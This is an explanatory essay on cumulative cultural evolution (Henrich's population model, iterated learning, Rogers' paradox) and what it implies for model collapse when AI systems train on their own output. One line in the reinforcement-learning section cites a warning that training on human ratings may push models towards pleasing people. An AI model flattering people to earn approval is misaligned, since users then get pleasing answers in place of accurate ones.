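# Cumulative cultural evolution as evidence on when self-generated knowledge compounds or decays

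## What cumulative culture is and why it bears on AI training

Cumulative cultural evolution is the build-up, over generations, of skills and knowledge that no one person could have invented alone, such as kayak building and calculus. People get most of what they know from other people or from things other people made or wrote (social learning), and much less directly from the world (individual learning). Human societies therefore learn mostly from their own earlier output. Their tools and knowledge have improved over the long run, but some populations have lost skills they once had. The best-known cases are the Aboriginal Tasmanians and the Polar Inuit of Greenland.

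AI developers now run a similar process, because part of the text used to train new language models comes from older ones. The known danger is that when each model in a series learns from the output of the one before, rare content can disappear and quality can later decline. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. So far it is a laboratory result, and it has not occurred in any AI system in actual use, according to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*.

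Human culture and AI models can both learn from their own output, but culture has mostly improved by doing so, while models can degrade. Learning from one's own output therefore can't by itself determine the outcome. The difference must come from how the copying happens and what else is added along the way.

### Four criteria

The idea took its present form in the 1990s, when the psychologist Michael Tomasello, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson tried to define what separates human culture from the traditions of other animals. Tomasello compared it to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way, because a group keeps each improvement until somebody adds the next. Many definitions followed. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) reviewed them in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* and reduced them to four criteria, each necessary and together sufficient: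 somebody changes a behaviour or an artefact, others adopt the change through social learning, the change improves performance, and the sequence repeats so that one improvement follows another.

Each criterion excludes some cases. Without change, a culture stays as it is, and without social learning, a discovery is lost when its discoverer dies. First names change and spread but don't get better, so they fail on improvement. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, which experimenters introduced, but no meerkat has refined the practice, so it fails on repetition. "Performance" is the loosest word in the list. It covers whatever learners want from the thing they copy, from the sharpness of a blade to the look of a dress, and Mesoudi and Thornton concede that the field has thought too little about what counts as fitness here.

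The felling axe is a small, well-documented example. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, describes the trade axe that Europeans brought to North America in the 17th century. Its poll, the end of the head opposite the blade, was small and round, which made the axe a poor hammer and hard to swing accurately. Over the 18th century, American blacksmiths gradually gave it the heavy, flat poll that is now standard. Even this modest change took at least a century. The paper also cites Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1846 as evidence that no one could develop such technology alone. His crew spent a winter icebound at King William Island, where Inuit have lived for at least 700 years, and everyone eventually died of starvation and scurvy. They had the same brains as the Inuit and two years to use them, but they lacked the knowledge the Inuit had accumulated.

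Some researchers doubt that accumulation explains so much. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others argue that traditions last because they suit the human mind, so learners drift back to the same forms regardless of what they saw. Tom Griffiths and colleagues found good evidence of this by running chains of people in which each person studied pairs of numbers and then produced the pairs that the next person would study. This arrangement, in which each person learns only from the previous person's output, is called iterated learning. By the fifth person, every chain had settled on a straight line, including chains that began with random pairs. Boyd and colleagues accept the result but deny that it can account for tools. The Plains Indians' short, flat, sinew-backed bow suits hunting from horseback, and nobody is born with a leaning towards that design. Unlike the number pairs, a bow is tested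 against something outside people's heads, because it has to shoot.

The four criteria are also fairly easy to meet, and homing pigeons meet them. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, an experienced bird flew a route with a naive one, and the experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with a newcomer. After five generations of this, the routes were shorter than those of lone birds or fixed pairs. But a route can only shorten until it is straight. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that human success depends on further features that no one has yet found in animals, such as recombining separate traditions or inventions that open up new problems (the car created a use for better tyres). *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* similarly distinguishes making better use of the natural phenomena a group already exploits from bringing new ones into use, and credits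 the diversity of human culture to the latter. An AI lineage could improve in the way the pigeons' routes did and still fall far short of human cumulative culture.

### Producing, testing, choosing, copying

The improvement in Mesoudi and Thornton's list is an outcome, and comparing people with AI systems requires knowing what causes it. It helps to split the process into four steps: producing variants, testing them, choosing what to copy, and copying it.

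An example from Boyd and colleagues contains all of them. A man sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker and less tapered, and a different plait holds the sinew on. The man copies all three features, although only the plait makes the difference. Someone first had to try that plait. The arrow's flight was an environmental test, meaning contact with the world that shows whether a practice or a claim works. The man's decision to copy the bow that shot farther was selective copying. He also had to reproduce the plait well enough for it to hold, which depends on transmission fidelity, or how much of a skill survives one act of copying.

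People can improve a technology without inventing anything, by choosing well what to copy. An Inuit hunter who takes his bow design from the best local bowyer and his plaiting from the best neighboring hunter may end up with a better bow than anyone had before, without needing to know why it is better. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, report that laboratory groups can also improve a technology without an accurate understanding of it, so long as people copy the successful solutions.

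The steps can fail separately. People can copy what is common or prestigious without anyone having tested it, and a group can find a better method that nobody adopts. The steps also compete for learners' time. In the simulation in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* (Nakata and Takezawa, 2023), each learner has a fixed number of practice rounds, so every round spent following a teacher is one not spent exploring. If a hard skill is taught too little, the next generation has nothing to build on.

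### How one model's output reaches the next

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training begins with existing text. The model assigns probabilities to the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, the algorithm lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true token. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* lists the trillions of human-made data points available for this training among the reasons chatbots came to dominate the field. In cultural evolution terms, this stage is almost entirely social learning, because the model learns from what people wrote about the world. To write text of its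 own, the model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

Synthetic data is text that a model wrote and that developers then use for training. Fresh data is new data from people or from the world. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, defines a lineage in which each generation trains on a fraction *f* of fresh data and a fraction 1 − *f* of synthetic data from the generation before. When *f* = 0, the lineage is a closed chain, like the one with the number pairs.

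Synthetic data can enter the mixture unintentionally. People post model-written text on the web, and developers collect web text to train the next model. In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues thought it inevitable that future models would learn from such mixed material. People's choices about what to post provide some selection, but they may favor convenient or amusing text over correct text.

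Developers also generate training text deliberately, by prompting a model to write exercises, explanations or new versions of scarce documents. Training on this text need not degrade the model. *Continually self-improving AI (2026)* describes a model that synthesised training data from a small collection of sources and learned more than it could have from the sources directly. The paper attributes this to volume: "Human data is better, but AI data is infinite."

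In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the output of a teacher model, which is often larger. This way of passing on knowledge is close to pure copying. Le cites work in which a student improved on a teacher of its own size, and other work in which repeated rounds narrowed what the model could express.

Reinforcement learning is fundamentally different because it tests the model's outputs. The model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more probable. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, started with no human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and reached a superhuman level. All its training material was its own output, but the rules of Go determined who won. Language models can also learn this way when a program can check their answers. In other cases the scores come from human ratings,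 which Brinkmann and colleagues warn may push models towards pleasing people. A verifier is any program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output before it is used in training. Its usefulness depends on how accurate its judgments are.

Unlike a teacher passing on a skill, a developer can copy a model's weights exactly. But a new model trained on that model's output has to rebuild the ability from examples, as an apprentice does, which is why Le counts this kind of training as social learning.

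### Who drew the comparison

*Machine Culture* (2023), whose authors include several leading researchers in cultural evolution, sorts the effects of AI on culture under variation, transmission and selection, the three parts of any Darwinian process. Most of it concerns what machines do to human culture, but it also discusses the loop in which models learn from machine-written text. The authors suggest that people may prove crucial to preserving diversity in that loop, but add that machines could probably find ways to preserve it without them.

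Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby, Shangmin Guo and Thomas Griffiths, who between them had done much of the founding work on iterated learning, compared cultural evolution directly with model collapse in a one-page letter to *Nature* on 19 September 2024. It appeared eight weeks after the journal published Shumailov and colleagues' paper. The letter, *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse* (Smith, Kirby and colleagues, 2024), also goes by a bolder title, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024). *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024) cites it for the bolder claim that findings from cognitive science can prevent collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the reasoning, though it mistakenly credits the letter to Shumailov. Repeated learning pushes a language towards whatever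 is easy to learn, while the need to be understood pushes it towards making distinctions, and a model that trains on its own output is subject only to the first pressure.

In an experiment by Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Smith, each participant learned an artificial language for 27 meanings from the previous participant's answers. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward (2026)* re-analyses the results and reports that, under plain copying, 27 distinct words shrank to between two and five within ten generations. When the experimenters removed words with more than one meaning from each training set, about 16 survived. A language passed along a closed chain of people therefore collapses much as models do, and a simple filter prevents much of the loss. This is strong evidence against the idea that societies and AI lineages differ simply because human minds copy better.

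*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports the view of Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that large models are less like learners than like markets, bureaucracies and the printing press, technologies that reorganise what people have produced and return a lossy version of it. If they are right, a lineage of models looks more like successive versions of one library than like a society, though it would still matter where new material comes from and who checks it.

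### Compounding and decay

Knowledge compounds when performance on a stated measure rises over several generations and each rise builds on what earlier generations produced. If a new model is better only because its developer bought more chips or more human text, its knowledge has not compounded. Knowledge decays when performance on the measure falls from one generation to the next.

Le separates two ways for that to happen. The first is lossy copying, in which the copy is on average worse than the original even though the world hasn't changed. For example, if a word makes up one in every 100,000 tokens, a sample of 30,000 tokens will miss it about three times in four, and a model that learns only from a sample without the word cannot pass it on. The second is stale knowledge, which is a faithful copy of something that is no longer true. More careful copying reduces lossy copying but does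 nothing about stale knowledge.

The choice of measure matters because variety (how many different things a group or model still holds), accuracy (how much of what it holds is right) and performance at a task can move in different directions. The shrunken languages in Kirby's chains had lost nearly all their variety but were easier to learn. In one of Le's experiments, simple word-counting models trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then on their own output kept 20% of their rare words after twelve generations. A filter that favoured rare words raised this to 56%, but made the models worse than the unfiltered ones at predicting Darwin's real sentences. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) simulates a case in which the quality of a shared archive falls while the model that learns from it gains skill, because feedback from people compensates for the decline.

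A single measure can also reverse direction during an experiment. Guo and colleagues trained language models on their own unfiltered output for ten generations and scored how regularly similar meanings took similar sentence forms. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation but fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so they would have reported an improvement if they had stopped at the third.

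## Mathematical models of imperfect copying

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich showed in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that a population's skill can rise over generations even when the average copy is worse than the original. Skill would fall if learners copied the average person, but they can copy the best one instead. It rises when the gain from choosing a better model is larger than the loss from imperfect copying. Henrich developed this mathematical model to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their tools after the sea cut them off from Australia, but it applies to any skill that people learn from each other.

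### Henrich's equation

In one model, each generation has *N* learners with varying skill at a task such as making straight arrow shafts. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation, but nobody copies perfectly. Each learner's skill is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high values. The peak of the curve lies α below the skill of the person copied, so α measures how much a typical copy loses. The width of the curve, β, measures how much the copies differ from each other. Most learners fall short of the person they copied, but a few in the upper tail do better.

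To find the change in average skill, Henrich uses the Price equation, an accounting rule that splits any evolutionary change into an effect of selection and an effect of transmission. In this model the effect of selection is the gap between the best person and the average one. For *N* draws from a Gumbel distribution, that gap averages β ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If copying were perfect, average skill would therefore rise by β ln *N* in one generation. The effect of transmission is the loss in copying. The copies peak α below the best person, but the long upper tail pulls their average 0.577β above the peak, so the average loss is α − 0.577β. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives:

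change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Setting the change in skill to zero gives the number of learners at which skill stays the same, exp(α/β − 0.577), where exp means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. Skill improves only if *N* is greater than this number.

Suppose that β = 1, and compare a hard skill (α = 8) with an easy one (α = 5).

| Skill | Learners needed | Change per generation, *N* = 4,000 | Change per generation, *N* = 800 |
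|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (α = 8) | about 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| Easy (α = 5) | about 83 | +3.87 | +2.26 |

If the pool of learners shrinks from 4,000 to 800, the hard skill starts to decay while the easy one keeps improving, but more slowly. The model therefore predicts that a small society will lose the skills that are hardest to learn, rather than decline in every skill.

Population size matters because copies better than the original occur only in the tail of the curve. With α = 8, about one copy in 3,000 is better. A pool of 4,000 learners produces such a copy slightly more than once a generation, on average, while a pool of 800 produces one about every four generations and loses skill in between. *N* counts only the people who might learn the skill and are in contact with each other. For Tasmania, Henrich reduced an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants to 800 by leaving out children, the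 sex that didn't practise the skill, and older people unlikely to learn anything new.

The threshold rises steeply with difficulty, because each extra unit of α/β multiplies it by 2.7. In simulations from the textbook chapter *Demography*, the threshold is about 639 learners for α = 7 and 4,806 for α = 9, close to the formula's 616 and 4,550.

The equation also shows that population size has a weaker effect than fidelity. Because *N* enters through its logarithm, doubling the number of learners adds the same 0.69β per generation, whether from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Reducing the copying loss α adds the full amount of the reduction per generation. Cutting α by a tenth, from 8 to 7.2, lowers the threshold for the hard skill from about 1,670 learners to about 750.

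### Shared errors and varied errors

β measures how much learners disagree about what they saw, and it has a plus sign because disagreement can produce some learners who are better than their teacher. If apprentice net-makers make different mistakes, a few of them will tie a better knot than their teacher by luck or experiment, and the next generation can copy those few. If every apprentice ties the same knot slightly too loosely, even the best apprentice's net has that fault, and the next generation copies the loose knot and loosens it further. In the extreme case, where β = 0, skill falls by α every generation however many learners there are.

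Henrich therefore distinguishes two ways a skill can be hard to copy. If learners all go wrong in the same way, α is large and β is small, which is the worst combination. If their errors vary widely, both are large, and selection can act on the variation. Raising β from 1 to 1.25 while α stays at 8 cuts the threshold from about 1,670 learners to about 340.

Nakata and Takezawa found a related effect in a simulation where teachers lead students along a route through a network towards a reward. Skill was less likely to accumulate when teachers always demonstrated the route they rated highest than when they chose a route with some randomness.

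Variation helps only if it produces a better version and someone can recognize it. The same applies to AI models trained on selected output. If a model makes the same mistake in every answer, a verifier can reject them all but has no good one to pass on, and drawing more answers won't help.

### Losing a trait altogether

Henrich's model represents a skill as a single number that moves up or down. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, objects that technology and science advance by distinct inventions that depend on earlier ones. For example, James Watt added a separate condensing chamber to Newcomen's steam engine, and algebra could be developed only after a basic number system existed.

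A 2012 model by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland counts separate traits instead. A group starts with a few traits and can then lose one, invent an entirely new one, combine two it already has, or modify one. Lewis and Laland found that fidelity, which determines how easily traits disappear, mattered more to accumulation than invention, combination or modification did. *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2016), a critical review of this family of models, also reports the finding that high fidelity is crucial.

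A small gain in copying fidelity can matter a great deal when fidelity is already high. Suppose that a group passes each trait on to the next generation with a fixed probability. If the probability is 90%, a trait lasts ten generations on average, because the average lifetime is one divided by the chance of loss. At 98% it lasts 50 generations, and at 99% it lasts 100. Going from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the trait's average lifetime, whereas going from 50% to 51% adds almost nothing. Doubling the average lifetime increases the number of traits the group holds at any time as much as doubling the rate of invention would.

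Longer trait lifespans matter even more when one improvement has to build on another. If each improvement to a tool takes 20 generations to appear, the tool has a 12% chance of surviving that long at 90% fidelity and an 82% chance at 99%. For three improvements in a row, the chances are about 0.2% and 55%. Longer lifespans also make it easier to combine traits, since a group can combine two traits only while it still has both.

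Copying from several people protects a trait in a different way. Magnus Enquist and colleagues argued this in *One cultural parent makes no culture* (2010), and Andersson and Read summarise the result as showing that fidelity and the number of role models both strongly affect how long traditions last. If people either have a trait or lack it, and everyone learns from one person with a 90% chance of success, the share of people with the trait shrinks by a tenth every generation. If everyone has it at the start, 35% still have it after ten generations and almost nobody does after fifty. The trait eventually disappears at any fidelity below 100% unless people reinvent it.

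Suppose instead that each learner has two teachers and needs to copy the trait successfully from only one. With the same 90% fidelity, the trait settles at about 99% of the population, because the second teacher usually makes up for a failure with the first. Even at 60% fidelity, it settles at a little over half. Below 50% it dies out, because someone with a rare trait then passes it on to fewer than one learner on average. Extra teachers can therefore make up for a good deal of copying error, provided they don't all lack the same knowledge. In a closed chain of AI models, each model has only one teacher, or cultural parent.

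### What if learners can't find the best person?

Henrich assumes that every learner finds and learns from the most skilled person in the population. This is hard to believe in a population of thousands, and Andersson and Read point out that the expert would also have to train the whole next generation. The model also makes the strong assumption that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians usually use for extremes such as floods and earthquakes. This distribution might describe the gap between a grandmaster and a class of novice archers, but it is less obvious that it describes adult archers in general.

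Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested both assumptions. When he replaced the Gumbel distribution with a normal one (the symmetrical bell curve), larger populations could still sustain harder skills, as Henrich found, but population size made less difference and the thresholds changed. A normal distribution has a thinner upper tail, so extra learners are less likely to include someone exceptional. With equal variances and β = 1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 learners raises the best person's lead over the average by 2.3 units under the Gumbel distribution and by only about 0.8 under the normal one.

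How people choose whom to copy turned out to matter far more. Vaesen tested this on a 2009 simulation by Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas, who had adapted Henrich's model to explain a burst of new tools and art in the late Stone Age. In the simulation, children learn from a parent and may then learn from a more skilled adult, with a preference for the most skilled. When Vaesen had learners choose an adult at random instead, the effect of population size almost disappeared except in very small populations. When he made them conformist, favouring adults of typical skill, it disappeared completely. Even with the original preference, populations of 250 and 1,000 could sustain skills of largely the same difficulty.

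In laboratories, Western participants tend to imitate successful people, but there is also good evidence that people conform to the majority. Henrich and a co-author found evidence that Fijian villagers copy prestigious people, but Vaesen pointed out that nobody had similar evidence for living hunter-gatherers. Early humans may also have learned most of their crafts from relatives, which would have limited their choice of whom to copy. Vaesen concluded that nobody knows which tendency dominated in the Stone Age.

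In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) modelled a technology as a string of parts whose value depends on how the parts fit together. Changing one part can make many others work less well, as when a different arrowhead spoils an arrow's balance. Each learner copied someone from the previous generation, with a small chance of error in every part, and was more likely to choose someone whose version worked well. After 100 generations, populations of 500 outperformed populations of 10 when the parts interacted little. The advantage disappeared when the parts interacted heavily, and in the cases the researchers checked, even 10,000 learners did no better than 10.

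They give two reasons. The first is that, with many interactions, the best versions are only slightly better than the rest, so learners often copy an inferior one. The second is that good versions don't last. If a technology has 50 parts and each has a 1% chance of being copied wrongly, 39.5% of copies contain at least one error, and with heavy interaction a single error can undo most of what earlier generations achieved. A large population may well contain an excellent version of a tool, but it gains little if nobody can identify it. When learners could always identify the single best person, population size mattered again over most of the range, though not when copying was very inaccurate.

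### Does α measure complexity?

Andersson and Read raise a different objection: Henrich uses α to mean two things. In the equation, α is the loss in copying, but when he applies the equation to history, he treats α as the complexity of the tool. Because α never changes, the equation describes how well people perform one skill of fixed difficulty. It can represent bone points becoming cruder, but not a simpler kind of point replacing a more complicated one.

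Henrich's prediction that a society's toolkit will become simpler also depends on a step outside the equation. He assumes that people give up a skill once they perform it too badly for it to be useful, and that the hardest skills go first. Andersson and Read see two gaps in this step. First, a declining skill may turn into a simpler version that is easier to learn, in which case α falls and the decline stops. Second, a society will lose skills only if some of them are close to the limit of what its population can sustain. If 20,000 people have only skills that 20 learners could maintain, cutting the population to 5,000 would not make them lose any. Andersson and Read think foragers were in roughly this position, since each small group had to be able to do everything for itself.

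This objection is hard to settle without measurements of α and β. Henrich's graphs mostly use values of α/β above 4, and Read complained in 2006 that this choice inflates the populations required. A skill needs about 1,670 learners when α/β is 8 but only 11 when it is 3. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would one day estimate α and β by experiment. Until someone does, the equation shows that a threshold can exist, but not whether a given tool in a given society was near it.

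A constant α also produces unlimited growth, because a population above the threshold improves by the same amount in every generation. In his tutorial *Model 9*, Mesoudi describes a remedy from his 2011 paper, which lets α increase with average skill on the grounds that better techniques are harder to learn. Skill then rises until the loss in copying cancels the gain from selection, and it levels off at a higher point in larger populations. Andersson and Read reply that this again confuses skill with complexity, since a craftsman can get better at making the same bow without making it harder to learn how. They would expect skill to level off for other reasons, such as physical limits or a lack of further benefit, as in picking berries.

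### The defenders' reply

Henrich anticipated several of these objections. He repeated the calculation with a logistic distribution, another symmetrical bell curve, and again found a threshold that rises with difficulty. He also argued that assuming perfect choice of whom to copy makes his conclusion safer, because if skills decay even when everyone learns from the best person, they should decay more readily when people choose badly. According to Andersson and Read, he defended the Gumbel distribution in the same way in 2006, since its long upper tail also favours improvement. Vaesen accepts this reasoning for explanations of loss. For explanations of gain, such as that of Powell and colleagues, assuming perfect choice weakens the conclusion because it makes gains too easy to produce.

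The reply defends only part of Henrich's claim. It is right that poor choices about whom to copy make decay more likely, but they do so in large populations as well as small ones. If learners choose at random, a skill with a high α declines whatever the value of *N*, so a fall in population can't be the cause. Henrich's explanation therefore still requires people to choose fairly well.

Henrich's treatment of learning from parents has a similar weakness. He assumes that learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, and finds that this multiplies the whole equation by *p*. Progress or decline slows, but the threshold stays the same. This holds only if children copy their parents with no average loss. If they lose as much as other learners do, the gain from selection shrinks by the factor *p* while the loss stays the same. In that case, with *p* = 0.5,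 the threshold for the hard skill rises from about 1,670 learners to about 2.8 million.

Later work from the same side assumes less about how people learn. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, including Henrich, simulated 50 groups that began with 10 individuals each. In the main runs, everyone initially learned only from their own experience, but the tendency to learn from others, and to learn from adults other than a parent, could evolve. The researchers say that their simulation doesn't assume learning from non-parents, and they call a critique of related models on this point "misplaced". In their accompanying mathematical model, heavy reliance on social learning still requires copying that is accurate compared with what individuals can work out alone, access to people who know different amounts, and some ability to pick out those who know more.

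The two sides disagree less than the tone of their debate suggests. Andersson and Read reject population size as the main driver of cultural complexity but accept it as one possible factor, and they think the idea of a contest between creative and destructive forces is too robust to dismiss. Laboratory experiments also give the models some support. Derex and colleagues report that skills accumulate more readily in them when copying is more faithful and when groups are larger or partly connected. Population size has the weakest theoretical backing of these factors because its effect depends so heavily on the others.

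More faithful copying leaves less time for exploring, however. Nakata and Takezawa simulated teaching 10,000 students the shortest route to a goal five steps away. After a single round of teaching, only 5.75% reached it on their next attempt. Longer teaching raised performance over the generations when the task was too hard for anyone to master alone in the time available, but on easier tasks groups did better if they spent more of their time exploring.

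Learners often can't see skill itself, only results, such as how many tapirs a hunter has killed, and those depend on the length of his arrows, how long he pursues his prey, and luck. Henrich shows in an appendix that selection improves an underlying skill in proportion to how much that skill contributes to visible success and how strongly success attracts imitators. If arrow length makes little difference to the number of kills, copying the best hunters will do little to improve arrows, and errors in copying can make them worse even in a large population.

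## Mathematical models of copying with and without checks against the world

The learners in Henrich's model can see who performs well, even if they can't see why. Learners often have less information than that. A child learns a language from people who learned it the same way, and has no correct version to compare it with. Models of iterated learning describe what happens to knowledge along such a chain. The outcome depends on whether learners can also get evidence from the world, and on whether the world changes.

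### A closed chain ends at what its learners expect

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that a closed chain of rational learners eventually loses whatever its first member was taught. All the learners start with the same prior, which assigns a probability to each possible hypothesis before any evidence. After seeing some examples, a learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the chance that the hypothesis would have produced those examples, then rescales the results to add up to one. The learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities and uses it to produce examples for the next learner.

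Suppose that people in a fishing village believe either that fish bite best at dawn or that they bite best at dusk. Everyone leans towards dawn, with a prior of 0.7 against 0.3. Each learner hears one story about a good catch from a teacher, and the story fits the teacher's own theory nine times in ten. The other 10% is noise. A dawn story raises the learner's probability for dawn from 0.7 to 0.95, and a dusk story lowers it to 0.21. The chance that the learner ends up believing in dawn is therefore:

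- with a teacher who believes in dawn, 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.88
- with a teacher who believes in dusk, 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.28

If a share *x* of learners in one generation of many such chains believe in dawn, the share in the next generation is 0.88*x* + 0.28(1 − *x*). The share stops changing when *x* = 0.28/(0.12 + 0.28) = 0.70, which is the prior. If the first teacher believes in dusk, the chance that a learner believes in dawn is 28% after one generation, 45% after two, 65% after five and almost 70% after ten. If the first teacher believes in dawn, that chance falls from 88% after one generation towards the same 70%.

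The general proof uses a property of Bayes' rule. If the hypotheses already occur in the proportions of the prior, each example turns up exactly as often as a learner would expect before hearing any. Some examples shift learners towards dawn and others towards dusk, but on average these shifts cancel out. In symbols, the sum over all data *d* of P(*h* | *d*)P(*d*) equals P(*h*), so the next generation has the same proportions. This holds for any number of hypotheses and any amount of data, provided that the chain can get from every hypothesis to every other. Unlike the first lesson, which enters the chain only once, the prior influences every learner.

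More faithful copying slows the loss of the first teacher's influence but doesn't prevent it. With 10% noise, that influence halves in less than one and a half generations. With 1% noise, halving takes about 14 generations, but the chain still ends at 70%. The original belief would last forever only if copying had no errors and no story could fit two theories equally well.

Ending at the prior can improve knowledge as well as degrade it. The village ends up 70% in favor of dawn regardless of its starting theory or when the fish bite. That is an improvement if it started with the wrong theory and fish bite at dawn, but decay if it started with the right theory and they bite at dusk. Griffiths and Kalish stress that a prior needn't be an instinct. It includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt, such as knowledge from other subjects, memory limits and the general biases of a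 learning method. For language models, Guo and colleagues treat the biases a model brings to its training as the prior.

### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

The result depends on learners choosing a hypothesis at random in proportion to its updated probability. Griffiths and Kalish also studied learners who always adopt the most probable hypothesis. They note that gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis.

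In the fishing village, the probability of dawn is only 0.21 after one dusk story, so a learner of this kind believes whatever the story supports. Each generation misunderstands its teacher 10% of the time in either direction, so in the long run half of the learners believe in dawn, and the prior has no effect. If noise exceeds 30%, however, a single story cannot overcome the prior, and everyone believes in dawn after one generation.

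The prior has a different effect when some of the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose half of all stories fit both theories equally well. A learner who hears one of these relies on the prior and always picks dawn. With 10% noise in the other stories, about 92% of learners end up believing in dawn, whether their prior for dawn is 51% or 89%. A slight leaning that everyone shares can therefore lead nearly everyone to the same belief. An outsider who saw only the final beliefs might wrongly infer that the evidence or the instinct was strong.

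### Adding evidence from the world

Real learners usually get some evidence of their own. *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (Beppu and Griffiths, 2009) models chains in which each learner receives both data from the world and information from the previous learner. In one version, the previous learner passes on examples that look just like data from the world. In the other, the previous learner passes on all its beliefs, including the probability it assigns to each hypothesis.

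*Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results for both versions, in the mathematics and in experiments with people. When learners passed on examples, those at the end of the chain did no better than someone who had seen only their own data from the world. When learners passed on their full beliefs, later learners eventually found the truth, however little data each of them had. Passing on full beliefs is equivalent to giving each learner all the data seen earlier in the chain.

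The fishing village shows why. Suppose that fish really bite at dusk, and that each learner also sees one catch in person, which happens at dusk nine times in ten. The same calculation as before gives these long-run results:

| What each learner receives | Chance of believing in dusk, the true theory |
|---|---|
| One story from the teacher | 30% |
| One catch seen in person | 72% |
| One catch and one story, treated alike | 68% |
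| One catch and the teacher's probabilities | approaches 100% |

Learners who see a catch are more than twice as likely to be right as those who only hear stories. But learners who see a catch and also hear a story are right slightly less often than those who only see the catch. The story only repeats a guess that already includes the village's leaning towards dawn, and the learner counts it as another catch. When teachers pass on probabilities, each dusk catch multiplies the odds for dusk by nine and each dawn catch divides them by nine. After ten learners have seen nine dusk catches and one dawn catch between them, the odds are about 18 million to one in favour of dusk.

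Some contact with the world is therefore enough to stop a chain of learners from drifting all the way to their prior. For knowledge to accumulate, each new learner also has to receive what earlier learners found out, in a form that separates evidence from guesses.

Human teaching usually falls between passing on examples and passing on every probability. Whalen and colleagues simulated learners sorting eight objects into two groups of four. Each learner saw the correct group for two, four or six of the objects and received the previous learner's complete answer, but not that learner's confidence in it. Errors fell over the first few generations and then levelled off, often before learners had found the correct answer. In an experiment with 927 people recruited online, errors followed much the same pattern. The researchers had set the model's parameters using part of the same experiment, so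 this match is weaker support for the model than it would otherwise be.

Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, argues that knowledge can accumulate without people communicating beliefs about hypotheses, because otherwise people could never have acquired the ability to communicate such beliefs. Bryson accepts that communicating them speeds up accumulation.

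The objection is sound, but the result still holds for a single chain, where each learner has only one predecessor and so can't choose whom to copy. Henrich's learners don't pass on probabilities either, but their skill can accumulate because they copy the person who performs best. They learn something about what worked from performance, much as learners in Beppu and Griffiths's chain do from stated probabilities.

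### Rogers' paradox

In all these models the truth stays the same. If the world changes, even perfectly copied knowledge can become out of date, and someone has to find out what is true now. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, asked who would bother to do so if copying were easier. He was examining an argument made by some sociobiologists, who study behaviour as a product of natural selection. They held that culture must on the whole benefit those who have it, because natural selection would otherwise have removed the capacity for it. Rogers tested this argument on an imaginary species, the "snerdwump".

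Snerdwumps live in a world with two possible states, each of which calls for a different behaviour. In each generation the world is reshuffled with probability *u*, after which either state is equally likely. The right behaviour is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so knowledge from before a reshuffle is worth nothing on average. Some snerdwumps learn individually and always find the right behaviour, but learning reduces its value to them by *c*, to 1 − *c*. The others copy a random member of the previous generation, which involves no such reduction.

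Let *q* be the share who learn individually, and *v* the average payoff of a copier. With probability *q*, a copier copies an individual learner, whose behaviour was worth 1. Otherwise it copies another copier, whose behaviour was worth *v* on average. In both cases the behaviour loses its value if the world is reshuffled in between, so

*v* = (1 − *u*)[*q* + (1 − *q*)*v*]

When almost everyone learns individually, a copier earns about 1 − *u*. This is more than an individual learner earns as long as *u* is smaller than *c*, so natural selection makes copying more common. But copiers then increasingly copy each other, and what they copy gets older. Copying stops spreading once it pays no better than learning, which is when *v* = 1 − *c*. Putting this into the equation gives the share that must still learn individually:

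*q* = *u*(1 − *c*) / [*c*(1 − *u*)]

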